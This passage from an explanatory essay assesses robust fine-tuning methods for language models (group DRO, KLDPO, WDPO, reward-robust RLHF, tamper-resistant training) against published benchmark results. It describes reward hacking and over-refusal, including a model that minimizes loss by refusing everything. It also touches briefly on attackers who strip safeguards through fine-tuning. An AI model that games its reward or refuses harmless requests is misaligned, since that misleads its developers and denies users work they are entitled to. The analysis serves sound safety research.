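The first line finds the change of size ρ to the weights that raises the loss fastest, and the second updates the weights using the gradient at the changed weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Sharpness-aware training favors solutions around which the loss is flat. Suppose two solutions have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, and changing the weights by v adds 50v² to the first loss and v² to the second. Standard training selects the first. If the weights can change by at most ρ = 0.1, the worst-case losses are 0.60 and 0.21, so sharpness-aware training selects the second. A flat solution may also perform better on new data, but this needs testing because the training accounts for changes in the weights, not in the data.

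In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply worst-case training to language models but perturb only the parts of the network most relevant to safety. They train a simple classifier to separate safe responses from unsafe ones using the network's last-layer activations, then perturb the 1% of neurons that best match the direction this classifier finds. To save time, they use the two-gradient update only once every several steps. They also point out that training can guard against changes in both the data and the weights by minimizing the sum of the two worst-case losses.

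Tamper-resistant training is meant to withstand much larger changes to the weights, which someone with a copy of the model might make to remove its safeguards. The trainer copies the network, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for some number of steps and measures how harmful it has become. The trainer then updates the original network to make the same attack less effective, while a second term in the objective preserves ordinary performance. The uncertainty set contains only the attacks the trainer simulates, so an attack that uses more training steps, different data or different settings may fall outside it.

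### Preference training and DPO

Developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. The usual model of these choices, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each response a reward r and assumes that

probability of choosing the first response = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator picks it 73% of the time.

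The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first trains a *reward model* to predict the rewards from the annotators' choices. The developer then adjusts the language model π to maximize

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where the reference model is the language model before preference training. As Sahu and Wells set out, the best solution gives response y the probability

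π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same exponential formula as for the KL ball, with rewards in place of losses and β in place of the temperature. RLHF uses it to favour responses with high rewards, and the KL ball uses it to emphasize examples with high losses.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

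r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. If the annotator chose response y⁺ over y⁻, the loss for that pair is

ℓ = −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a pair with loss ℓ, the model assigns probability e^(−ℓ) to the annotator's choice. The model starts out identical to the reference model, so this probability is initially 50% and every pair has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

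To make DPO robust to a KL ball around the preference data, we put its losses into the objective from the four-example calculation:

min over π of τ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)].

The gradient of this objective is Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ, with the same exponential shares qᵢ. Each update therefore computes the DPO losses, converts them into shares and takes an ordinary gradient step weighted by those shares. Sahu and Wells call this kind of method KLDPO and the Wasserstein version WDPO.

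If the four losses in the table came from preference pairs, the model would assign probabilities of 82%, 67%, 55% and 14% to the annotators' choices. The last pair would get 62% of the next update, whether the annotator had noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong button.

At the first update, all the losses are 0.69, so all the shares are equal and KLDPO is identical to DPO. The two diverge only as the model learns some pairs faster than others. The radius can therefore change even when the temperature is fixed. In this example, it grows from zero to 0.31 as the losses spread out.

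Sahu and Wells apply the same sets to a different preference method, REBEL. It draws two responses from the current model and trains the model so that the change in their relative probabilities matches the difference in their rewards. The loss is a squared error, which is simpler to analyse than the logarithm in DPO, but unlike DPO, REBEL needs a reward model.

### Guarding against a bad reward model

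The reward model may itself be wrong. A language model can then learn to produce responses that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Reward-robust training uses several reward models r₁, …, r_K and solves

max over π of min over k of [average of r_k] − β × (KL divergence from the reference model).

Suppose three reward models score one response 9, 8 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first response has the higher average (6.3 versus 5.7), but its lowest score is 2 rather than 5, so training on the lowest score for each response favors the second. The objective above is less strict because it averages each reward model's scores over all responses before taking the lowest average.

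Taking the lowest score in effect penalizes disagreement among the models. If the three models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 0.85 below the true reward, and this gap grows in proportion to the standard deviation. The penalty counteracts the optimizer's curse because the responses with the luckiest scores tend to be ones on which the models disagree. It doesn't correct errors that the models share. If all three overrate long answers because they learned from the same annotators, the lowest score will also be too high, just as a budget set fails when rain soaks all the cargo.

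The method can also be used when no reward model is wrong. Sahu and Wells describe an approach that fits a mixture of reward models to represent people with different preferences. Maximizing the lowest reward then means optimizing for the least satisfied group, which is group DRO applied to people's preferences.

### Group DRO needed regularization

Researchers tested these ideas on classifiers before they applied them to today's language models, and group DRO has the longest record. Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets with a misleading shortcut in each:

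- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and in only 1,521 pairs does the second sentence contain one and still follow from the first.

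They fine-tuned standard networks and measured accuracy on new examples from the group where each network did worst. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with standard training first, then with group DRO.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Strong penalty on large weights | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% / 76.9% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% / 41.1% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
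| MultiNLI | 65.7% / 66.4% | – | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With the usual settings, standard training and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. A network that fits all its training data has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group to concentrate on. It is close to optimal for both objectives, although it may have memorized the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognize others like them. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO did no better than standard training here. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead.

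Both kinds of regularization, penalizing large weights and ending training early, stop the network from fitting all the training data. The objective determines which groups the remaining errors fall on. Group DRO keeps them from falling mainly on the rare group, as they do under standard training.

Even with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network still overfit, with a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With the best value, C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

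### Balancing the data came close

A simpler remedy is to sample equally often from every group, without any worst-case calculation. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO after tuning both. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling therefore achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than standard training, while group DRO did 11 points better.

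They also showed why equal shares may not be enough. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some fixed set of shares, not necessarily equal, always gives the same solution as the worst-case objective. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such a set may not exist.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran a larger comparison. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. The table shows four of their seven methods. *Subsampling* cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

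| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drawing equally from each group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO averages 81.3% and subsampling averages 82.2%. The Waterbirds result is surprising because subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 photographs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn other features too. Subsampling discards 96% of the data to fix this small problem, which group DRO can correct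 without discarding so much.

Standard training also did much better here than in the earlier study, probably because of the wider search for good settings. It scored 85.5% instead of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 79.7% instead of 47.8% on CelebA. Group DRO's advantage therefore shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Much of the original advantage came from comparing group DRO with a weak version of standard training.

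All these figures depend on choosing the final network by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, group DRO fell to 65.6%, below the 73.5% for standard training with the network chosen by worst-group accuracy. So measuring the worst group when choosing a network can matter more than optimizing for it during training.

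### New domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested a harder kind of shift, in which the new data come from none of the training groups. For example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets, with 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

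Standard training averaged 67.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Most of that gap comes from one dataset, DomainNet. Without it, standard training averages 71.3% and group DRO 70.9%. No method beat standard training by more than one point under any of the three rules for choosing the settings.

Group DRO did not help because its ambiguity set contains only mixtures of the training groups. No mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains a sketch, so protection against the worst mixture need not carry over to sketches. On Waterbirds, the test groups also appeared in the training data, and only their proportions were uncertain. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups, but there is little sign that it protects against new groups.

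### What recent work has changed

Standard fine-tuning has become easier to beat on these tests, but the largest gains have not come from worst-case objectives. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) repeats the test on five of the seven datasets, starting from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from about 400 million examples. The table shows average accuracy. The last column covers images that CLIP matched poorly to their correct labels before fine-tuning.

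| Method | All images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 48.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.5% | 47.0% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (SAGM) | 67.3% | 46.9% |
| Averaging the weights during fine-tuning | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Staying close to the original model (CLIPood) | 78.1% | 57.1% |

Standard fine-tuning made the model worse, so these comparisons should include the original model as a baseline, much as portfolio tests include equal weighting. The sharpness-aware method gained 1.8 points overall but nothing on the poorly matched images. Averaging the weights over the course of training, which needs no inner maximum, gained 8 points overall and 6 on those images. CLIPood did best by keeping the weights and outputs close to those of the original model, a form of shrinkage. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning them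 all equally, and did not test group DRO.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises a further problem: the pretraining data often contain images like those in the test. A high score may then reflect earlier training on sketches and be weak evidence of how the model would handle something new.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for networks that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. It covers 7,402 trained networks and describes the gains from eight specialized methods as marginal. That seems slightly harsh, because one method, MOOSA, beat standard training on average accuracy in all ten main comparisons, by 1 point in recognizing sentiment, 2 to 6 points in recognizing actions and 8 points in diagnosing motor faults. But MOOSA gives the network extra puzzles to solve during training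 and does not minimize a worst case, and the eight methods did not include group DRO.

Other recent work tests what happens when the groups are right but the data within them change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the rarest group shifted. On CelebA, the accuracy of a method that had been slightly ahead on the original data fell by about 34.7% after a similar shift. The paper's own method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, held up better. This supports adding the missing kind of shift to the ambiguity set, although the researchers tested the kind of shift they had designed their method to handle.

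Knowing something about the new conditions can help far more. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a robust classifier a very small number of unlabelled examples from the new domain. It reports improvements of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA over standard training, while some competing methods did worse than standard training. Part of the improvement comes from the extra examples, which standard training did not use.

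Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO under harder conditions, with little data, a very strong shortcut and very few examples of the rare groups, even for validation. Methods that identify which features a network relies on and then correct the network generally did better than group DRO and balancing. The most consistent method alters images until the network's answer changes, uses a teacher to judge whether it should have changed, and adds to the training data the images that exposed a shortcut.

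The comparison is not entirely even, because the teacher supplies information that group DRO does not get. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, instead of using it from the start. Still, they give an important practical warning that group labels are often unavailable, and that a validation set with only a handful of rare examples is too noisy for choosing settings reliably, which is the step Idrissi and colleagues found most important.

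*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the misleading signal is simple and varies widely between groups, which suits methods that use group labels. The shifts in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets are subtler and involve many features.

The same paper shows that more data can reduce the need to correct for a misleading clue, in this case the colour of digits in images. With 500 training images, a network trained in the standard way was 69.0% accurate on new data, one trained with the best method for ignoring colour was 74.5% accurate, and one that saw only grey images was 82.0% accurate. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0%, 91.5% and 93.0%, so the best method's advantage over standard training fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.5.

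## What the record predicts for robust fine-tuning

Robust decisions have sometimes beaten ordinary ones in portfolios, inventory and scheduling. They did best when data were scarce relative to the number of choices, when the uncertainty set covered what later happened, and when the user tuned the set's radius on separate data. They also looked best when compared with a weak baseline, and their value depended on how easily people could correct a bad decision later. Fine-tuning meets some of these conditions better than others.

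### The conditions for success

In inventory, the advantage of the best worst-case ordering rule over SAA faded as data accumulated. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) found a similar pattern in learning from records of past actions which action to take in each situation. The robust policy was tested on shifts of the size it was designed to handle, and its lead over two non-robust policies was clearest when the training set was small.

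In fine-tuning, data are scarce mainly for rare kinds of request. A developer may adjust billions of weights using only a few thousand examples, but pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests effectively. A set of 20,000 examples might include only 30 in which someone disguises a dangerous question as fiction, and a worst-case objective can help most with rare requests like these.

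Robust methods also need to guard against the kind of shift that actually occurs. Li and colleagues simulated a shop with two products, where running out of the second costs more, so robust methods stock extra units of it. The robust orders could beat the ordinary one when demand rose mainly for the second product, but when it rose mainly for the first, they protected the wrong product and did increasingly badly as the assumed shift grew. Similarly, a model trained to resist disguised requests in English might refuse more English fiction without becoming any safer in other languages.

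A worst-case objective can't make up for missing information. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well models trained on census and traffic records predicted outcomes in new places or years. They found 169 moves that reduced accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. In about 80% of these, the main cause was that the same inputs now went with different outcomes. DRO is a standard remedy for this kind of shift, but its results varied greatly with the settings. A simpler remedy, adding data on how well people spoke English, cut one income model's loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1.

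Liu and colleagues expect less of this problem in language tasks, because the text usually contains the information needed. Safety is partly an exception. A question about the lethal dose of a drug may come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and the text may not show which.

The radius needs tuning, because Gotoh and colleagues found that radii set at the usual confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave very cautious portfolios. For a language model, the validation data must include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or tuning will favour whichever model refuses most.

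Li and colleagues also simulated ten shops that could move stock or place emergency orders once they knew demand. Under the robust plans, the shops bought more in advance and spent less on moving stock and emergency orders. This generally saved money when demand rose by more than the planner had assumed. But when advance stock was cheap and the planner overestimated the rise, the DRO plan called for so much stock that it cost more than the ordinary plan.

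Robust training has more to offer where a model's mistakes are hard to correct. A programmer can reject code that fails its tests, but nobody can take back an email that an AI agent has sent, or instructions for making a poison once someone has read them. Filters and human review are a form of recourse, and they can make an ordinarily trained model safer too.

### Whether the objective measures harm

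A retailer's cost, in dollars, directly measures the damage to the retailer. Fine-tuning instead uses a loss that rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the preferred answer, and a high loss need not mean serious harm.

Suppose two answers in a preference pair differ only in tone, and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 10%. In another pair, the rejected answer is dangerous, and the model gives the safe one a probability of 70%. A KL ball at a temperature of 1 weights each pair in inverse proportion to the probability of the annotator's choice, so the pair that differs in tone gets seven times the weight of the pair with the dangerous answer. Multiplying each loss by the severity of the harm would help, but someone would have to rate the severity for each pair.

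Yang and colleagues use a radius in the space of weights to reduce unsafe behaviour. This radius is even less directly related to harm, because it isn't defined in terms of requests or responses.

The objective may also omit the downside of caution. An inventory model includes missed sales, but training on a safety dataset that contains only harmful requests doesn't penalize refusing harmless ones. A language model could then minimize its loss by refusing everything, much as Scarf's rule sets the order quantity to zero when margins are thin.

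### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply methods from operations research to RLHF directly. They treat a model's choice among responses like an investor's choice among assets, with the reward model's scores as the estimated returns. If the scores for a prompt can be wrong by δ in total, standard DRO maximizes

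average score − δ × (highest probability given to any response).

The penalty does not depend on which responses score best. If three responses score 5, 4 and 3 and δ is 6, standard DRO gives each a probability of one third, so the scores no longer affect the choice.

Wang and colleagues instead minimize worst-case regret, the gap between the model's average reward and the best that any model could have achieved with the same errors. In the example, this gives probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%, so the model still hedges but keeps the ranking.

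Wang and colleagues trained a small model (half a billion weights) on one reward model and evaluated it with another. At the best point in training, standard DRO had raised the score from the second reward model by 0.79, an ordinary method called GRPO by 1.27, and the regret method by 1.43. A simpler version of the regret method raised it by only 1.17, so regret alone did not beat GRPO. The version that gained 1.43 also smoothed the worst case and enlarged the radius as the model moved away from its starting point. They used the second reward model to set the radius and tune other settings, so the method needs a better reward model than the one used in training. The scores also measure general preference rather than harm.

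Robust fine-tuning should work better if it targets regret instead of absolute loss. Inventory research is further evidence for this, since the ordering rule that did well with little data also minimized worst-case regret.

### Five predictions

Robust fine-tuning should help mainly under shifts that resemble those in training. Group DRO helped image classifiers when the proportions of known groups changed, but not when new kinds of image appeared. Published tests can miss this limit if they cover only the kind of shift the method targets. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, reports success under shifts in preferences and leaves reward hacking to future work. The prediction would be wrong if robust models kept their full advantage against kinds of attack invented after their training.

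The gains should also be smaller when compared with well-tuned simple methods, as they were for portfolios and image classifiers. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports average scores on five tabular datasets.

| Method | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
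| XGBoost (combined decision trees, no worst-case objective) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| DRO, chi-squared ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| DRO, CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| DRO, KL ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |

In the worst group, the best robust method scores 3.1 points higher than the standard network but only 1.8 points higher than XGBoost, and its average score is lower than both of theirs. For language models, the comparable baselines are sampling equally from each kind of request, stopping training early and keeping the model close to the original.

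Caution is likely to cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, or some loss of ability. Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability after safety training the "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* attributes much of it to safety examples that differ from the model's usual way of writing. Rewriting the examples to match improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary fine-tuning on one safety dataset. These side effects therefore depend on the data as well as the objective, so a fair comparison of robust and ordinary fine-tuning has to use the same examples for both.

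A certificate computed in training is unlikely to bound harm in use. After the model's release, users' requests can easily shift outside the ambiguity set, where the guarantee described in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) no longer applies. Even a valid certificate may limit rare failures only loosely. If it guarantees an average DPO loss of at most 0.05, the model could still favour the rejected answer on up to about 7% of pairs (0.05/0.69), because each such pair has a loss of more than ln 2, or 0.69.

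Finally, variability should fall more reliably than average harm. Bertsimas and colleagues found more stable decisions with little change in average performance, and the robust policy in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* also gave steadier results. To test this, a developer could repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds and data samples, then compare how much the rate of harmful responses varies. This is the least certain of the five predictions because the theory assumes a small radius and a well-behaved objective, and Liu and colleagues' finding that DRO is sensitive to its settings is evidence against it.

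### Objections to the comparison

Some people will object that language models face real adversaries, who look for gaps in a model's protection. Worst-case plans for a retail chain, by contrast, can be far too cautious because customers who want coats don't deliberately go to the shops that have none.

Attackers can search for failures, which is a good reason to take worst cases more seriously in fine-tuning. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer. Someone who asks once has a 0.01% chance of getting it, but someone who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 63% chance. Halving the failure rate lowers the 63% only to 39%, and real attackers search more skilfully than at random.

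But the attacker isn't confined to the set used in training, so the need for coverage is also greater. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that even systems with superhuman ability in a narrow domain were highly vulnerable to attack. It warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average ability. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and doubted that the techniques then available could make language models fully robust.

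Many failures involve no attacker. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* itself argues that the training process isn't trying to cause harm. If a few of the models that training could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are. For such accidents, the evidence from inventory and scheduling is more relevant, and a method that reduces the average failure rate may be better than one that focuses on the worst case.

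Another objection, which is largely correct, is that the theory doesn't apply to neural networks because they are high-dimensional and non-convex. Lam's theorem assumes a fixed number of decision variables, and Gotoh and colleagues assume concave rewards. Wang and colleagues' exact results assume that a model's responses to each prompt can be set independently, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. So no theorem rules out large gains from robust fine-tuning.

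However, high dimension is a reason to expect gains from any kind of regularization, not just a worst-case objective. The predictions also rest on both theory and the large studies of image classifiers, which used non-convex networks.

It is harder to answer the objection that preventing a rare catastrophe can justify a high price. If over-refusal costs a company $2 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, robust training is worth the price when it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. A comparison of average scores would not show this benefit.

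It is hard to show that the training achieves such a reduction, because a test with a few hundred requests can't detect it and the requests may not resemble the catastrophe. The company should also consider what else the $2 million would buy, since a separate filter or closer monitoring might reduce the risk more. The size of the possible harm is a strong argument for paying for protection, but we can't infer from it which protection works.

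### How to judge a claim

Someone assessing a robustly fine-tuned model could proceed as follows:

1. Identify the set that the training guarded against, and ask which real harms lie outside it.
2. Compare the model with standard fine-tuning and with a simple method that received as much tuning, using test data that influenced neither.
3. Test it on kinds of attack that the developers did not use, and let people adapt their attacks to it.
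4. Measure refusals of harmless requests and performance on ordinary tasks.
5. Compare the methods again at the same rate of over-refusal.
6. Repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary.

In this example, the company and all the figures are invented. The company uses group DRO on six kinds of attack and announces that its model gives 80% fewer harmful responses. Each rate of harmful responses below comes from 1,000 requests, and the "stricter" model is the equal-sampling model with more refusals in its training data.

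| Result | Standard | Equal sampling | Equal sampling, stricter | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, six known kinds of attack | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Range over five training runs | 8.1–12.3% | 2.9–5.2% | 1.8–3.3% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Harmful responses, new kinds of attack | 12.0% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tasks on which human attackers eventually succeeded | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
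| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| Score on a reasoning test | 71% | 70% | 68% | 67% |

The 80% figure is accurate, but it compares group DRO with standard fine-tuning on known attacks. Compared with equal sampling, the reduction on those attacks is 50%. On new kinds of attack, group DRO and equal sampling differ by only half a percentage point, well within the standard error of about 1.3 points, because group DRO's uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the six known kinds.

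If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests include 1,000 attacks. Group DRO would prevent 20 more harmful responses than equal sampling if all the attacks were of known kinds, and 5 more if they were all new. It would also refuse about 50,000 more harmless requests, or 2,500 to 10,000 for each harmful response prevented. That is far too many if the harm is an offensive joke, but it could be acceptable if the harm is help with a weapon.

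The stricter equal-sampling model refuses as many harmless requests as group DRO. It is half a point worse on known attacks and 1.5 points better on new ones, but both differences could be due to chance. Group DRO varies less between training runs, which is useful if it remains true over more than five runs. The company can fairly say that its model resists known attacks better than a standard one, but most of that improvement comes from balancing the data and refusing more often, and the worst-case objective adds little.

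## What tests of robustly fine-tuned language models have found

Most tests of robust fine-tuning measure how closely a model matches a set of preferences, which is weak evidence about harm. Yang and colleagues did count harmful responses. The number fell sharply, but the worst-case part of their method accounts for very little of the drop.

### A changed mix of preferences

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduced KLDPO and WDPO, the KL and Wasserstein versions of robust DPO. In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue short texts with a particular emotion. A classifier rated each continuation for anger and fear, and the training preferences followed a mixed score,

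α × anger + (1 − α) × fear.

They trained with α = 0.1, which puts 90% of the weight on fear, and tested the models at other values of α. DPO did best near 0.1 but got much worse as α rose. KLDPO and WDPO performed roughly the same across these values and beat DPO once α had changed. Sahu and Wells ran a similar experiment and found only "modest improvements" from the same two methods.

KLDPO and WDPO target this kind of shift. The same classifier defined the preferences and scored the results, and neither anger nor fear has much to do with safety.

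A second experiment used the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. The preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers trained each model on an equal mix of two ratings and tested it on five, three of which were not used in training, which made the test harder. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five. However, stopping DPO earlier might have closed part of the gap. Every model trained for four passes through the data, and in the paper's next experiment, which used other preferences, DPO did best after two.

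### A weak baseline

The third experiment measured general ability on six standard tests. KLDPO appeared to do far better than DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, later trained the same model with ordinary DPO, using preferences from the same reward model, and their DPO scores were close to KLDPO's.

| Test | DPO | KLDPO | DPO, trained by Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
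| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50% | 51% | 51.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 3% | 22% | 19.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29% | 31% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 44% | 36% | 38.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33% | 37% | 36.8% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams trained for different lengths of time, but the original DPO run still looks faulty. It scored 3% in mathematics, below the 8% that DPO scored in the same paper with a model an eighth of the size, and its instruction-following score fell to 53% after two more passes through the data.

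Neither comparison includes the model before preference training, so KLDPO may simply have harmed the model less. At the temperature of 0.01 used for these figures, a pair whose loss is 0.03 higher than another's gets 20 times the weight. Each update may therefore depend on a few pairs in a batch of 128, which could leave the model closer to where it started.

With the 1-billion-weight model, the DPO run did not have this problem, and the robust methods' lead was much smaller. KLDPO averaged 29.3% over the six tests and WDPO 29.2%, each at the better of two settings, compared with 28.3% for DPO stopped at its best point. Nearly all of the lead came from higher scores on following instructions.

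The WDPO in these experiments also solves only a loose approximation of the worst-case problem. The researchers found the usual penalty on the slope of the loss too noisy when they spread training over many processors, so they penalized the squared slope instead. The result is DPO with an ordinary regularization term whose weight is tuned.

Theory does not guarantee better average results either. The paper's error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^¼ for WDPO and 1/√n for DPO, where n is the amount of data, so sixteen times as much data halves the first bound and quarters the second. Sahu and Wells point out a missing step in the earlier proofs for robust DPO and prove that their own robust method can match the faster rate. These bounds measure the distance to each method's own ideal solution, so matching rates show only that a robust method need not learn more slowly.

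### Preferences from another source

Sahu and Wells ran a more informative test on new data. They trained Llama models on requests from HelpSteer2, with preferences from ArmoRM, and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate collection of human judgements about which answers are helpful and harmless. A pair of answers counts as a win if training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. REBEL is the regression method that Sahu and Wells made robust.

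| Method | Wins, 1 billion weights | Wins, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% (±1.6) | 72.9% (±1.4) |
| WDPO | 73.5% (±1.6) | 74.2% (±1.5) |
| KLDPO | 74.1% (±1.5) | 75.4% (±1.4) |
| REBEL | 73.8% (±1.5) | 75.0% (±1.4) |
| REBEL, Wasserstein ball | 76.1% (±1.4) | 76.9% (±1.2) |
| REBEL, KL ball | 76.4% (±1.3) | 77.3% (±1.1) |
| REBEL, chi-squared ball | 77.3% (±1.2) | 78.0% (±1.1) |

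Switching from DPO to REBEL, with no worst-case objective, gained about as much as switching to KLDPO, a robust version of DPO. Making REBEL robust added another 1.9 to 3.5 points, generally more than robustness added to DPO. This is the best evidence for robust preference training, because the gain carried over to data from another source and did not shrink when the baseline was better.

The gains are still small relative to the noise. The largest, 3.5 points, is 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, assuming that the margins are standard errors and the results are independent. The methods were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison may be more reliable than if the results were independent.

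A win is also weak evidence of what the model would write. If the model starts out 100 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one and ends up 50 times as likely, the pair counts as a win, even though the model would still give the rejected answer far more often.

### Does the set have to match the shift?

Jian and Yang's method guards against three kinds of shift at once: changes in the proportions of six groups of examples, as in group DRO; changes in the prompts, which the method simulates by perturbing the numbers that represent the words; and changes in the preferences themselves. They also trained versions that guard against only one kind. The table shows by how many percentage points each version raised accuracy in the worst group compared with DPO. The model was Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights, and the data were the emotional texts from the GPT-2 experiment.

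| Version guards against | No shift | Group proportions change | Synonyms replace words in prompts | Preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Prompts | +6.0 | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.9 |
| Preferences | +0.5 | +1.8 | +2.8 | +1.8 |

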